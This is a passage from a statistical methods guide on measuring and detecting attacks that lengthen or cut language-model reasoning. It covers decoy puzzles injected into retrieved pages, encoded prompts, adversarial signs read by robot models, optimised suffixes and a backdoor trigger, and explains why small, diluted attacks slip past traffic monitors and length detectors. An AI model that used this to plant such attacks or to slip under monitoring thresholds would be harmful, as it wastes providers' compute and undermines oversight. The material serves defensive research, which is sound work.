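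Comparing mean token counts instead of mean logarithms makes the problem worse. On the chat prompts, the longest 10% of responses contained 35.7% of the total length, so a few runs can dominate the mean. Under a log-t distribution without a token cap, the mean does not exist, so the sample average keeps jumping upward as longer runs appear and never settles, however much data is collected. A token cap makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on where the provider or experimenter set the cap.

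### More questions or more runs

An experimenter usually wants to know what an attack does across many questions, and the effect may differ from one to the next. A planted puzzle might double the reasoning on an easy question and add little to a hard one. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true log ratio across questions. If the experimenter uses *Q* questions and runs each one *K* times clean and *K* times attacked, the variance of the average log ratio is

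(*t*² + 2*s*²/*K*) / *Q*.

The term 2*s*²/*K* is the noise in the comparison on one question, and it shrinks as *K* grows. The term *t*² is the true difference between questions, which extra runs of the same questions do not reduce. Averaging over *Q* questions divides both terms by *Q*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general form of this result for comparing two models' scores on the same questions. Here the clean and attacked prompts take the place of the two models.

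The number of questions needed for 80% power is 7.85 (*t*² + 2*s*²/*K*) / (ln *r*)². To detect an average increase of 20% with *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.2, the experimenter needs 128 questions with one run per question on each side, or 22 questions with ten runs. Even with unlimited runs per question, the experimenter would need at least ten questions. The 128-question design uses fewer runs in total than the 22-question design, 256 compared with 440.

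For a fixed number of runs, using more questions never makes an increase harder to detect and usually makes it easier. The noise term, 2*s*²/(*QK*), depends only on the total number of runs, so dividing those runs among more questions leaves it unchanged while *t*²/*Q* falls. The table shows the smallest average length ratio that 400 runs, half clean and half attacked, can detect.

| Questions | Runs per question on each side | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.2 | *t* = 0.5 |
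|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.90 |

*Smallest length ratio detectable with 80% power from 400 runs, with s = 0.5*

The division makes no difference if the attack has the same proportional effect on every question (*t* = 0). But if the effect varies widely, the experimenter learns very little from five questions, however often they run them. The true figures for five questions are even higher, because so few questions give only a rough estimate of *t*.

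Miller's example shows the same thing for scores. With 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Asking ten times as many questions once each would reduce it to about 4.2.

More runs per question make sense when questions are scarce or expensive. The 30 problems of AIME'24 are a fixed set, and an optimised suffix may require a separate search for every question. If preparing a question costs as much as *c* pairs of runs (one clean, one attacked), the most economical number of runs on each side is

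*K* = (*s*/*t*) √(2*c*).

With *s* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.2, this gives 25 runs on each side if preparation takes as many resources as 50 pairs, and five if it takes as many as two pairs. Estimating *s* and *t* separately also requires some repeated runs, since a single run on each side mixes the two kinds of variation.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs, since that variation may move into the differences between questions. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The same can happen with reasoning length, because any accidental difference between the greedy clean run and the greedy attacked run then counts towards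 *t*.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that calculates how many test items a comparison of two models needs. The library's power function works with right-or-wrong scores, so an experimenter who measures token counts still needs the formulas above or a simulation. The library can also treat all the runs of one question as a cluster when it calculates a confidence interval. Without that step, an experimenter might count 20 questions with ten runs each as 200 independent comparisons. If *t* = 0.5, this would make the standard error look half as large as it is.

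### An attack diluted in live traffic

A provider cannot run every customer's request a second time without the attack. It sees only a stream of mostly ordinary requests, so an attack changes the average much less than it changes the attacked requests. If an attacker lengthens the reasoning on 1% of requests by 30%, and these requests would otherwise have been of average length, the overall mean rises by 0.3%.

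Live traffic also mixes easy and hard requests, so assume a CV of 1.5. If the provider compares the mean length in two time windows, one before the attack and one during it, the number of requests it needs in each window is

*n* = 15.7 × 1.5² / 0.003² ≈ 3.9 million.

About 39,000 requests in the second window would be attacked. If requests average 1,000 reasoning tokens, the attack would have added nearly 12 million tokens by the time the provider had an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing average logarithms instead of means would reduce the requirement only to about 2.7 million requests per window.

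The number of requests needed per window falls with the square of the shift in the mean. If the same attacker reached 10% of requests, about 40,000 requests per window would be enough. An attack that made the reasoning 20 times as long on 1% of requests would raise the overall mean by 19%. The provider could detect it with about 3,700 requests per window, even allowing for the extra variation the attack creates.

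Dividing the traffic by customer, application or source document can reduce the dilution. If the attack lengthens reasoning by 30% in half of one application's requests, that application's mean rises by 15%, which can be detected with fewer than 2,000 requests per window. But a provider that tests 1,000 applications at the 5% level can expect about 50 false alarms per window. Preventing most of them requires a stricter threshold, which roughly triples the number of requests needed.

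### Cumulative sums and changes in demand

A small shift that is invisible in one window may become clear if it persists. **Cumulative-sum monitoring**, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive windows. Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be the number of standard errors by which the mean length in window *i* exceeds its normal level. The provider updates a running total,

*C<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *C<sub>i−1</sub>* + *z<sub>i</sub>* − *k*),

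and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold *h*. The allowance *k*, usually half the shift the provider wants to detect, pulls the total back towards zero while traffic is normal. A lasting increase larger than *k* pushes it upward window after window.

Suppose the provider handles 100,000 requests an hour and the CV is again 1.5. The standard error of an hourly mean is 0.47% of the mean, so the 0.3% increase is only 0.63 standard errors. A test of a single hour against a known normal level would detect it about 9% of the time. With *k* = 0.316 and *h* = 5, CUSUM would detect it after about 15 hours on average and raise a false alarm about once every nine days. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but delay detection of an attack.

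This calculation assumes that the provider knows the normal level exactly and that it stays constant, which is unrealistic for live traffic. Users ask for different things at weekends and during exams, and a new coding product can bring in thousands of long requests in a day. Suppose coding requests average 5,000 reasoning tokens and all others average 1,000. If the share of coding requests rises from 20% to 20.14%, the overall mean rises by about 0.3%, the same increase as under the attack. CUSUM accumulates both increases in the same way. Collecting more requests makes it more certain that the mean has changed, but doesn't show why.

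A provider can correct for some of this drift by comparing the same hours of the week, or by calculating a separate mean for each kind of task and combining the means in fixed proportions, so that a change in the mix of tasks has no effect. Drift within each kind of task remains, for example if users start sending harder coding problems. The provider should also restart the comparison whenever it changes a model or its default effort setting. To detect an attack that raises the mean by only 0.3%, these corrections would have to be accurate to a small fraction of a per cent.

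### Checking requests one at a time

A provider can look for individual requests that seem abnormal instead of watching the average. The simplest way is to flag any response longer than a fixed limit, but a limit that suits one kind of task may be useless for another. *RecurGuard* (Aziz and Kibria, 2026) compared two such rules with four other detectors on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in the 12-configuration experiment.

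One length rule flagged any response longer than the 99th percentile of a set of clean responses, and the other flagged any response more than three standard deviations above the clean mean. Aziz and Kibria calibrated both rules on short question-answering tasks from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then tested every detector on two published attacks, OverThink, which is Kumar and colleagues' decoy-puzzle attack, and ExtendAttack, which encodes the user's question so that the model must decode it first. They also ran ordinary tasks to count false alarms: SQuAD questions, Python programming problems from HumanEval, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and news articles from CNN/DailyMail to summarize.

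RecurGuard, their own monitor, examines the content of the reasoning as the model generates it. It splits the text into 64-word chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It raises an alarm after several chunks in a row repeat earlier reasoning, add little new, and have little to do with the user's question. The other detectors check for highly repetitive text, a missing answer, or a final answer unrelated to the question.

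| Detector | OverThink caught | ExtendAttack caught | SQuAD flagged | HumanEval flagged | GSM8K flagged | CNN/DailyMail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length above 99th percentile | 100% | 100% | 1% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Length over 3 standard deviations above mean | 100% | 100% | 1% | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| Repetitive text | 100% | 96% | 1% | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Missing answer | 98% | 92% | 0.5% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
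| Answer unrelated to question | 100% | 96% | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| RecurGuard | 99% | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

*Attacks caught and ordinary tasks wrongly flagged, from Aziz and Kibria*

The length rules caught every attack but also flagged 69% and 80% of the ordinary coding tasks, which would make them unusable for a service that handles code. RecurGuard flagged 1% of those tasks but caught nearly all the OverThink attacks. The detector that compared the final answer with the question failed on summaries, because a good summary resembles the article more than it resembles the short instruction to summarize it.

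The comparison puts the length rules at an avoidable disadvantage. Aziz and Kibria calibrated RecurGuard on a mixture of all four kinds of task, including 30 of the 100 HumanEval problems in the table, but calibrated the length rules only on short answers. A 99th-percentile limit calculated from coding tasks would flag only about 1% of similar coding tasks. Whether it would still catch the attacks depends on how long the model's ordinary coding responses are. The 69% and 80% therefore reflect a provider applying one limit to different kinds of work, and a separate limit for each kind of task might do much better.

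Even on a single kind of task, the three-standard-deviation rule can also flag more normal responses than expected. About 0.13% of responses would exceed the limit if their lengths followed a normal distribution, but about 1.5% would under a log-normal distribution with *s* = 0.5. Reaching the token cap doesn't prove an attack either. The missing-answer detector flagged 17% of the ordinary coding tasks, which means the model gave almost no answer on them, probably because it had used up its tokens.

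The attacks in the table also caused very large increases. OverThink raised the average output from 357 tokens to 8,155, a ratio of 22.8, and ExtendAttack had a similar effect. Output appears to have been capped at 8,192 tokens, which would have limited the average ratio to about 23. Detectors that usually catch increases this large might still miss one of 20% or 30%, which would leave most requests well within the ordinary range.

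Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. It would catch 99 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. RecurGuard's best false-alarm result was zero in 150 SQuAD questions not used to calibrate it, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 25,000 false alarms a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 ordinary requests with no false alarms.

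## Building benign controls

An attacked prompt usually differs from the clean prompt in several ways. For example, the decoy attack of Kumar and colleagues adds a few hundred tokens to a retrieved web page. In one case, the added text comes before the article and has a different subject. It tells the model to solve a puzzle before using the page and to include the word "true" or "false" in its answer. Any of these changes may be responsible if reasoning gets longer, and a comparison with the clean prompt shows only their combined effect. A benign control shares some of these features with the attacked prompt, which lets an experimenter rule them out as causes.

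### Differences in input length

Input length is the easiest difference to check. Kumar and colleagues tested several versions of their attack on OpenAI's o1 with five questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions that they paired with web pages such as Wikipedia articles. The clean prompts averaged 7,899 input tokens. A standard decoy template added 338 tokens on average, and the optimised decoy that lengthened reasoning most added 3,292.

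The decoy probably accounts for little of that larger gap. On DeepSeek-R1, the same version of the attack added only 364 tokens to clean prompts that averaged 10,897. The two models' tokenizers give almost the same count for FreshQA pages elsewhere in the paper, so o1's clean prompts and its most strongly attacked prompts probably contained different articles, or different versions of them. This mismatch is unlikely to explain an 18-fold increase in reasoning, since the 338-token template alone produced a 9.7-fold increase, but it would be a serious problem for a claimed increase of 20%.

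A similar mismatch affects one model in the paper's larger experiment. On murder mysteries from MuSR, a set of long stories that require deduction, the attack raised the average input of xAI's Grok from 1,180 tokens to 5,840. Inputs to the other eight models grew by about 340 tokens on the same stories, so Grok's length ratio is not directly comparable with theirs.

Longer input does not reliably mean longer reasoning. In another test of o1 on five FreshQA questions, the clean prompts averaged 1,145 input tokens and the model used an average of 922 reasoning tokens. With 7,899 input tokens, it used 751. The questions may have differed, so isolating the effect of input length requires a control in which only the length changes.

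### Two meanings of "length-matched"

A control can match the attacked prompt in input length or in reasoning length, and papers may call either one "length-matched". Matching input length helps to find the cause of an increase. If adding 340 tokens of harmless text leaves reasoning length unchanged but adding a 340-token decoy multiplies it by ten, the amount of added text is not the cause.

To match on reasoning length, the experimenter collects harmless tasks that need as much reasoning as the attacked prompts, then checks whether a detector can tell the two apart. A detector that flags both is responding to length alone. The ordinary coding tasks that set off Aziz and Kibria's length rules served as this kind of control.

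An experimenter can't estimate an attack's effect from tasks matched on reasoning length, because choosing tasks for their long reasoning forces the length ratio towards 1, even if the attack works perfectly.

### Controls and what they rule out

| Control | What it shares with the attacked condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Null comparison (a second set of clean runs) | Model, settings and period | Random variation or drift at the provider |
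| Neutral text of equal token count in the same place | Input length and position | Any added text would do the same |
| Reworded prompt | A change of wording | Any edit would do the same |
| Same instruction with a trivial task | Instruction, format and length | The instruction matters, not the task's difficulty |
| Random suffix of equal length | Length, position and odd appearance | Any strange string would do the same |
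| Trigger shown to a model without the backdoor | The trigger's words | The trigger's ordinary meaning changes the length |

An experimenter can make a simple null comparison by randomly dividing the clean runs into two groups and treating one as attacked. With the ten made-up runs from the first section, there are 252 ways to choose five "attacked" runs. In 22% of these choices, all of which include the 2,060-token run, the "attacked" mean is at least 1.3 times the other mean.

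Comparing two halves of one batch of clean runs shows only random variation, because both halves come from the same period. To detect drift at the provider, the experimenter needs a second set of clean runs, collected alongside the attacked runs.

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, provides a null comparison on a current commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kassis ran the model three times on 280 graduate-level multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, using the same short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message). The median reasoning lengths were 582, 612 and 580 tokens, so the median varied by up to 5.5% with no change to the prompt. With a long system prompt describing a relevant profession, the medians were between 1,298 and 1,397 tokens, more than twice as high.

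Han, Wu and Chen (2026) ran the clearest test of neutral text in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*. Their attacker puts a sign in view of a robot's camera, and the model that chooses the robot's next action reads it. One sign describes a dilemma between saving a child and avoiding a collision, and asks for pseudocode and an explanation before the decision. When this sign was added to 100 road images, three models took 3.52 to 16.75 times as long to respond.

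The control was a paragraph about pottery and astronomy classes at a community centre, exactly 75 words long like the adversarial text. It multiplied response times by 0.97, 1.04 and 1.01, so reading 75 words was not enough to slow the models down.

The neutral paragraph differs from the attack in subject and gives no instructions. A third text, closer to the attack, asked the model to examine the road scene and reason step by step before deciding. It multiplied response time by 1.32 on Kimi-VL, 1.36 on Qwen3-VL and 3.52 on Gemma 3, so an ordinary request for careful reasoning can greatly increase response time by itself. On Gemma 3, responses to the attack took about 4.8 times as long as responses to this request and 16.75 times as long as responses to the clean image.

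Han and colleagues measured time in this comparison, and time is an imperfect substitute for token count. When they placed a printed sign in front of a real camera, Qwen3-VL took 2.06 times as long but generated 2.71 times as many tokens.

A harmless rewording can also change reasoning length. Kumar and colleagues tried to make o1 reason more by paraphrasing the text to be vaguer. It reasoned less, with a length ratio of 0.78. An automated prompt optimiser with the same aim gave a ratio of about 0.64. The tests used five questions. If each was run once and log length has a standard deviation of 0.5, noise alone would give a ratio of 0.78 or lower about one time in five. The result shows how far a ratio can move without a successful attack, but it doesn't establish that paraphrasing shortens reasoning.

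The same paper also tests paraphrasing as a defence, but the comparison lacks a control because a second model paraphrased only the poisoned text. On MuSR, the target model then used 820 reasoning tokens on the attacked prompts, 1.5 times the 544 it used on the clean ones. Paraphrasing also cut the attacked input to 668 tokens, while the clean input remained at 1,174. Paraphrasing both texts would show how much of the attack survives the defence.

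One control keeps the same instruction but replaces the decoy with a trivial task. This control is useful because a model spends tokens working out what to do about a strange instruction as well as solving the decoy. Kumar and colleagues print a trace in which the model suspects an attempt to make it do something unusual and decides to answer from the story alone. With a different instruction, the model begins the decoy but judges the full solution too long and assumes the answer. The wording around the same decoy can therefore change how much the model reasons.

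A control with a trivial task separates the effect of the decoy's difficulty from the effect of the instruction and added text. One version of the attack tells the model to solve a Markov decision process, a mathematical problem about choosing actions under uncertainty, and to insert "true" in its answer if the result exceeds 7. The control could instead tell the model to insert "true" if 4 + 5 exceeds 7, with neutral text to make up the missing length. If the control triples reasoning length and the full attack multiplies it by ten, the instruction and added text account for the factor of three, and the decoy's difficulty accounts for a further factor of about 3.3.

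An optimised suffix often looks like gibberish, and gibberish alone may affect the model. The control for this is a random suffix with the same number of tokens, drawn from those the search was allowed to use. Shuffling the optimised suffix gives a closer match because it changes only the order of the tokens. If shuffled versions work equally well, the effect comes from the tokens the search found rather than their order.

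### Controls for a backdoor

A backdoor needs two kinds of control, because the attacker changes both the prompt and the model. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to skip their reasoning whenever a prompt ended with a trigger such as "What do you think?". They compared these models with "Direct Prompt", which adds "Answer directly without thinking" to the prompt of a model without the backdoor. Their table gives average output length, which includes the answer as well as any reasoning.

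| Model | Untrained: clean | Untrained: told not to think | Backdoored by fine-tuning: clean | Backdoored by fine-tuning: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 1,957 | 1,771 | 1,487 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,952 | 1,561 | 2,179 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1,820 | 1,579 | 1,900 | 70 |
| Marco-o1 7B | 889 | 534 | 904 | 9 |
| QwQ 32B | 1,919 | 1,619 | 1,212 | 10 |

*Average output tokens, from Zhu and colleagues ("untrained" means without backdoor training)*

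The "Direct Prompt" condition gives untrained models, which have no backdoor, a real instruction to reason less, so it is not a placebo. Output became 10 to 20% shorter on the DeepSeek models and 40% shorter on Marco-o1. With 1,000 test questions, run-to-run variation is an unlikely explanation. The comparison tests whether an attacker could get the same result just by asking. Measuring the effect of the trigger's own words would require adding "What do you think?" to the untrained models' prompts, which the paper's main comparison does not do.

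Backdoor training also changed output length on clean prompts. QwQ's clean output fell by 37%, from 1,919 tokens to 1,212, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's rose by 12%. These shifts hardly matter when the trigger cuts the output to ten tokens, but they could hide a modest effect or be mistaken for one.

Four conditions are enough to separate the trigger from the training. The experimenter runs the backdoored and untrained models with and without the trigger, then calculates

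log effect = [ln *L*(backdoor, trigger) − ln *L*(backdoor, clean)] − [ln *L*(untrained, trigger) − ln *L*(untrained, clean)],

where *L* is the typical reasoning length in each condition. Suppose the trigger lengthens reasoning from 1,600 to 2,400 tokens on the backdoored model, and from 2,000 to 2,100 on the untrained one. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.05, so the backdoor accounts for a factor of 1.5/1.05 = 1.43. Comparing 2,400 with the untrained model's clean length of 2,000 would give only 1.2.

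The extra conditions quadruple the total number of runs needed for the same precision. With *n* runs in each condition, the variance of the log effect is 4*s*²/*n*, compared with 2*s*²/*n* for a simple comparison. Matching the simple comparison's precision therefore takes twice as many runs per condition, and there are twice as many conditions. The total changes if the untrained model's spread differs from the backdoored model's.

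### When irrelevant text lengthens reasoning

Text that is irrelevant to a question can still lengthen the response. Kassis compared five system prompts while keeping the user's message the same. The main prompts were long profiles of how members of a given profession work. The controls were the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", a one-sentence role taken from the profile, a general guide to scientific rigour, and a profile from an unrelated field. The unrelated profile was the one closest in size to the relevant one, with a median difference of 0.05%.

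| System prompt | SuperGPQA | ChemBench | BioProBench error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 1,360 | 518 | 460 |
| One-sentence role | 1,547 | 536 | 529 |
| General rigour guide | 2,403 | 849 | 1,363 |
| Unrelated profile | 2,219 | 752 | 1,064 |
| Relevant profile | 2,390 | 794 | 1,043 |

*Mean output tokens, including reasoning, from Kassis*

On SuperGPQA, the model produced 1.76 times as much output with the relevant profile as with the helpful-assistant prompt, but only 1.08 times as much as with the unrelated profile. For organic chemistry questions, for example, the unrelated profile was a surface physicist's. Without this control, the increase could have been attributed to relevant expert knowledge. Across eight of the study's benchmarks, the ratio of output with the relevant profile to output with the unrelated one ranged from 0.91 to 1.08.

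This rules out relevant expertise as the main cause, but doesn't identify what the cause is. The unrelated profiles are several thousand tokens long, and they also include instructions for the model to check its work, consider other explanations and meet a list of completion criteria. Kassis notes that the controls do not isolate factors such as length or tone. A description of pottery classes, repeated with variations to the same length, would be a better test of length alone.

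The difference in instructions may also explain why the unrelated profiles had a large effect when the robotics study's neutral paragraph had almost none. Other possible explanations are that the profiles are far longer than 75 words, that they appear in the system prompt instead of an image, and that the models differ. The short baseline prompt sometimes led to no reasoning. In a related test on 286 SuperGPQA questions, Gemini produced reasoning tokens for 85.0% of questions with the short prompt and 98.6% with the profile.

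Harmless instructions can also shorten responses. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gave models simple questions with a catch, such as one about a document that does not exist. DeepSeek-R1 answered none of the 25 questions about nonexistent material correctly within 1,000 tokens, but it got all of them right within that limit when the prompt included instructions on how to respond. The same change raised o3-mini's score only from 0 to 12%. These scores combine correctness with brevity, so they give no length ratio, but they suggest that a benign instruction can greatly shorten one model's response and do little to another's.

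### Harmless tasks with long reasoning

*DNR Bench* is also a source of controls matched on reasoning length. It contains 150 prompts that are easy for people but tend to draw long responses from reasoning models. Some contain impossible arithmetic, some repeat irrelevant details, and others lack the information needed for an answer. None contains a hidden instruction from a third party, so a detector that flags them is detecting long or unproductive reasoning rather than an attack. That reasoning may still be worth stopping.

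The benchmark's headline figure of up to 70 times more tokens than necessary uses the length of GPT-4o's response as its denominator. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the figure is not a length ratio as defined here. A ratio of 70 could reflect a very short GPT-4o answer as much as a very long chain of reasoning, so an experimenter has to run the prompts on the model under test and measure the response lengths.

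Bamgbose and colleagues also developed their prompts by looking for cases where models failed, partly by counting tokens. The prompts are therefore useful for stress-testing a detector, but the proportion it flags is a poor estimate of its false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic. The control set should also include difficult mathematics and programming tasks, since users send those every day.

To match the lengths, the experimenter can sort the attacked runs into ranges, such as 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and choose enough harmless tasks to fill each range. The experimenter should choose tasks using one set of runs and test the detector on new runs, because a task chosen for a single very long pilot run will usually have shorter reasoning the next time. If the logarithm of length varies as much between runs of the same task as it does between tasks, and both kinds of variation are normal, a task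 whose pilot run was four times the typical length will typically be only twice the typical length when repeated.

### How to match the prompts

The experimenter should count tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer or use the input count the provider returns. Words and characters are less reliable, because a random suffix may take many more tokens than ordinary English of the same length. Kassis matched profiles by bytes, which came close for most pairs but left a difference of 10.2% in the worst case.

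The length tolerance should apply to the added text, not the whole prompt. On DeepSeek-R1, the attacked FreshQA prompts in Kumar and colleagues were 3 to 5% longer than the clean ones, so with a 5% tolerance on total length, the clean prompt would count as a matched control even though it lacks the added text. For a 338-token decoy, a 2% tolerance allows a difference of about seven tokens. The control text should also go in the same place as the decoy, with the same headings, line breaks and quotation marks around it.

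One text per control is rarely enough, because a particular paragraph may have an effect of its own. Let *u* be the standard deviation of the log effect across possible neutral texts. If the experimenter uses *M* texts and divides *n* runs equally among them on a single question, the variance of the control's average log length is

*u*²/*M* + *s*²/*n*.

More runs reduce only the second term. If *u* is 0.1, the 95% margin for a single text is about a factor of 1.2 in either direction, however often the experimenter runs it. Five texts reduce the factor to about 1.09. The robotics study's single neutral paragraph is therefore good evidence that added text in general does not have a 3.5-fold effect, but weak evidence that it does not have a 10% effect.

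The conditions should run in random order within the same period. In a simple design, each block contains two clean runs (the second for the null comparison), one neutral-text run and one attacked run of the same question, shuffled separately for each block. Ten blocks for each of 20 questions make 800 runs. Every condition needs the same model version, effort setting and token cap.

Failed calls can bias comparisons even in a balanced design. In the first pass of Kassis on SuperGPQA, 27.9% of calls with the shortest system prompt ended in a provider error, compared with about 1% for each of the three long ones. Kassis retried the failures and kept only questions with a valid response in every condition. Each condition then has the same questions, but its sample of lengths may still be biased. The cause of the errors is unknown. In the worst case, the provider would have dropped the longest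 27.9% of runs, and each retry would have replaced a long run with a shorter one. With *s* = 0.5, the measured mean would then be about 26% too low, and an attack that had no effect and no failed calls would appear to lengthen reasoning by 35%. Experimenters should record failures separately for each condition and investigate any large difference before comparing lengths.

The experimenter should choose the control texts and the main comparison before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily keep rewriting a neutral paragraph until it has no effect, or drop the control that makes the attack look weak. Kassis fixed the questions, the pairing of profiles and the planned comparisons before the main runs, and did not revise the pairings afterwards.

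### The claim determines the control

No text is neutral in every experiment. The robotics study used irrelevant text as its control, but Bamgbose and colleagues cite a study by Rajeev and colleagues that used it as the attack, in which short triggers unrelated to the question tripled models' error rates. Han and colleagues also put published attack prompts on their signs. Four prompts from a text-based attack called ThinkTrap gave time ratios between 0.94 and 1.03, much like the pottery paragraph. Kumar and colleagues' decoys had little effect on two of the models but multiplied response time by 2.42 to 3.84 on Gemma 3.

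The right control depends on what the experimenter claims. It helps to write the claim as "*X* lengthens reasoning more than *Y* does", because *Y* is then the control. If the claim is that a poisoned page costs an application more than the original page, the control is the original page, because the company pays for the extra tokens whether they come from the puzzle, the instruction or the added length. If the claim is that a hard puzzle causes the increase, the control is an easy puzzle with the same instruction. If the claim is that a search found an unusually effective suffix, the control is a random or shuffled suffix.

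A control can also remove the effect under study. Suppose the claim is that any irrelevant sentence lengthens reasoning. Comparing a sentence about cats with one about pottery would give a ratio near 1 even if both doubled the reasoning length. The experimenter should instead compare many irrelevant sentences with the clean prompt, and use a null comparison between runs of the clean prompt to measure how much reasoning length normally varies.

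The same runs with profession profiles on SuperGPQA show an increase of 76% or 8%, depending on the control. A developer deciding whether to load a profile needs the 76% figure, because the alternative is a short prompt. The 8% figure is the relevant one for a researcher who claims that matching the profile to the subject makes the model write more.

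## Estimates and tests suited to skewed, capped and grouped data

An experimenter with a suitable control has two sets of run lengths and must choose a summary statistic to compare them. Different statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an attack works.

### Which summary to compare

The right summary statistic depends on the harm being measured. A company that pays for tokens needs the mean, because the mean times the number of requests gives the number of tokens billed. The median or the **geometric mean** (the exponential of the average log length) is more useful for measuring the effect on a typical run. An upper percentile, such as the 90th, suits questions about delay, because the slowest runs affect waiting users most. The share of runs that hit the token cap also matters, because those runs may end without an answer.

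This example uses the ten made-up clean runs from the first section and assumes a token cap of 8,000. Attack A has no effect on most runs but occasionally traps the model in a loop, so its ten runs use 540, 620, 700, 780, 840, 900, 980, 1,080, 8,000 and 8,000 tokens. Attack B adds a round of checking to every run but keeps the model from wandering, so its runs use 980, 1,010, 1,040, 1,080, 1,100, 1,120, 1,140, 1,160, 1,180 and 1,190 tokens.

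| Summary | Clean | Attack A | Ratio, A | Attack B | Ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,000 | 2,244 | 2.24 | 1,100 | 1.10 |
| Geometric mean | 932 | 1,251 | 1.34 | 1,098 | 1.18 |
| Median | 890 | 870 | 0.98 | 1,110 | 1.25 |
| Second-longest run (a rough 90th percentile) | 1,340 | 8,000 | 5.97 | 1,180 | 0.88 |
| Runs at the cap | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | | 0 of 10 | |

Attack A more than doubles the bill but slightly shortens the median run. Attack B lengthens the median run by a quarter but adds only 10% to the bill, and its longest runs are shorter than the longest clean runs. An experimenter who compared only medians would dismiss Attack A, even though it is the more expensive of the two.

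Ten runs are too few to be sure about attack A's loops with any summary. If two of the 20 runs would have hit the cap even without the attack, both would be among the ten attacked runs about 24% of the time. The 95% interval for attack A's true rate of cap hits is 6% to 51%.

The mean and the geometric mean give the same ratio only if the attack leaves the spread of log length unchanged. For log-normal lengths,

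ratio of means = ratio of geometric means × exp((*s*<sub>attack</sub>² − *s*<sub>clean</sub>²)/2).

If an attack raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 without moving the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean rises by 32%. A test on average logarithms would not detect this increase, however many runs it used. The experimenter should therefore choose the main summary statistic before seeing the data and report the others beside it.

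### Why the mean can depend on the cap

If attack A's loops never end by themselves, the same attack gives a ratio of means of 1.44 with a cap of 4,000 tokens, 2.24 with a cap of 8,000 and 7.04 with a cap of 32,000.

A heavy tail can have a similar effect without any endless loops. The log-t distribution has no finite mean because the probability that log length exceeds *y* falls only as a power of *y*, while the length itself, e<sup>*y*</sup>, grows exponentially. Ever rarer runs therefore add ever more to the average. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* avoids the problem by counting every run longer than the cap as exactly as long as the cap. For a cap of *C* tokens, the resulting mean is

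E[min(*L*, *C*)] = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*C*</sup> P(*L* > *n*) d*n*.

This mean keeps growing with *C*. The table shows the result for a log-t distribution with a tail parameter of 3, a scale of 1 and a median of 500 tokens, which is about as spread out as the distribution for the average chat prompt. The attack doubles the length of every run.

| Token cap | Clean mean | Attacked mean | Ratio of means | Clean runs at the cap | Attacked runs at the cap |
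|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 910 | 1,470 | 1.61 | 6% | 13% |
| 16,000 | 1,300 | 2,200 | 1.68 | 2% | 3% |
| 64,000 | 1,880 | 3,110 | 1.66 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The ratio of medians is 2 in every row, but the ratio of means is always below 2. Raising the cap brings it closer to 2 only up to a point, because the few runs that reach a very high cap dominate both means, and each of them counts as the same number of tokens with or without the attack. At extreme caps the ratio would fall back towards 1. Real lengths may not follow a log-t distribution that far out, but a ratio of means still has little meaning unless the experimenter states the cap.

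### What to do with runs that hit the cap

A cap usually pushes the measured ratio towards 1, because it removes more tokens from the longer set of runs. The ratio is therefore too low when the attack lengthens reasoning and too high when the attack shortens it. A cap can also exaggerate an increase if the attack, like attack B, lengthens ordinary runs but prevents very long ones, because the cap would then shorten only the clean runs.

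Discarding the capped runs makes the estimate worse. Without its two 8,000-token runs, attack A averages 805 tokens, so it would appear to cut the bill by 20% when it actually more than doubles it.

The simplest remedy is to report the share of capped runs in each condition. A difference in those shares may be the attack's main effect. The experimenter can also compare percentiles that lie below the cap. The cap does not affect the median if fewer than half the runs reach it, or the 90th percentile if fewer than a tenth do.

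If the deployed service uses the same cap as the experiment, the capped mean may be the right figure for cost, because customers never pay for tokens beyond the cap. The bias from capping matters when the experimenter wants to know how long the model would have continued without the cap, or to apply the result to a service with a different cap.

Survival methods can handle runs that hit the token cap. Statisticians developed them for medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so their full survival time is unknown, as is the full length of a capped run. To fit a model, the experimenter finds the parameters that maximize the likelihood of the whole set of runs. Each finished run contributes the probability density at its length, and each capped run contributes the probability of going beyond the cap. Survival curves, which show the share of runs still going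 after each number of tokens, need no assumed distribution and can combine runs with different caps, but they give no information beyond the highest cap.

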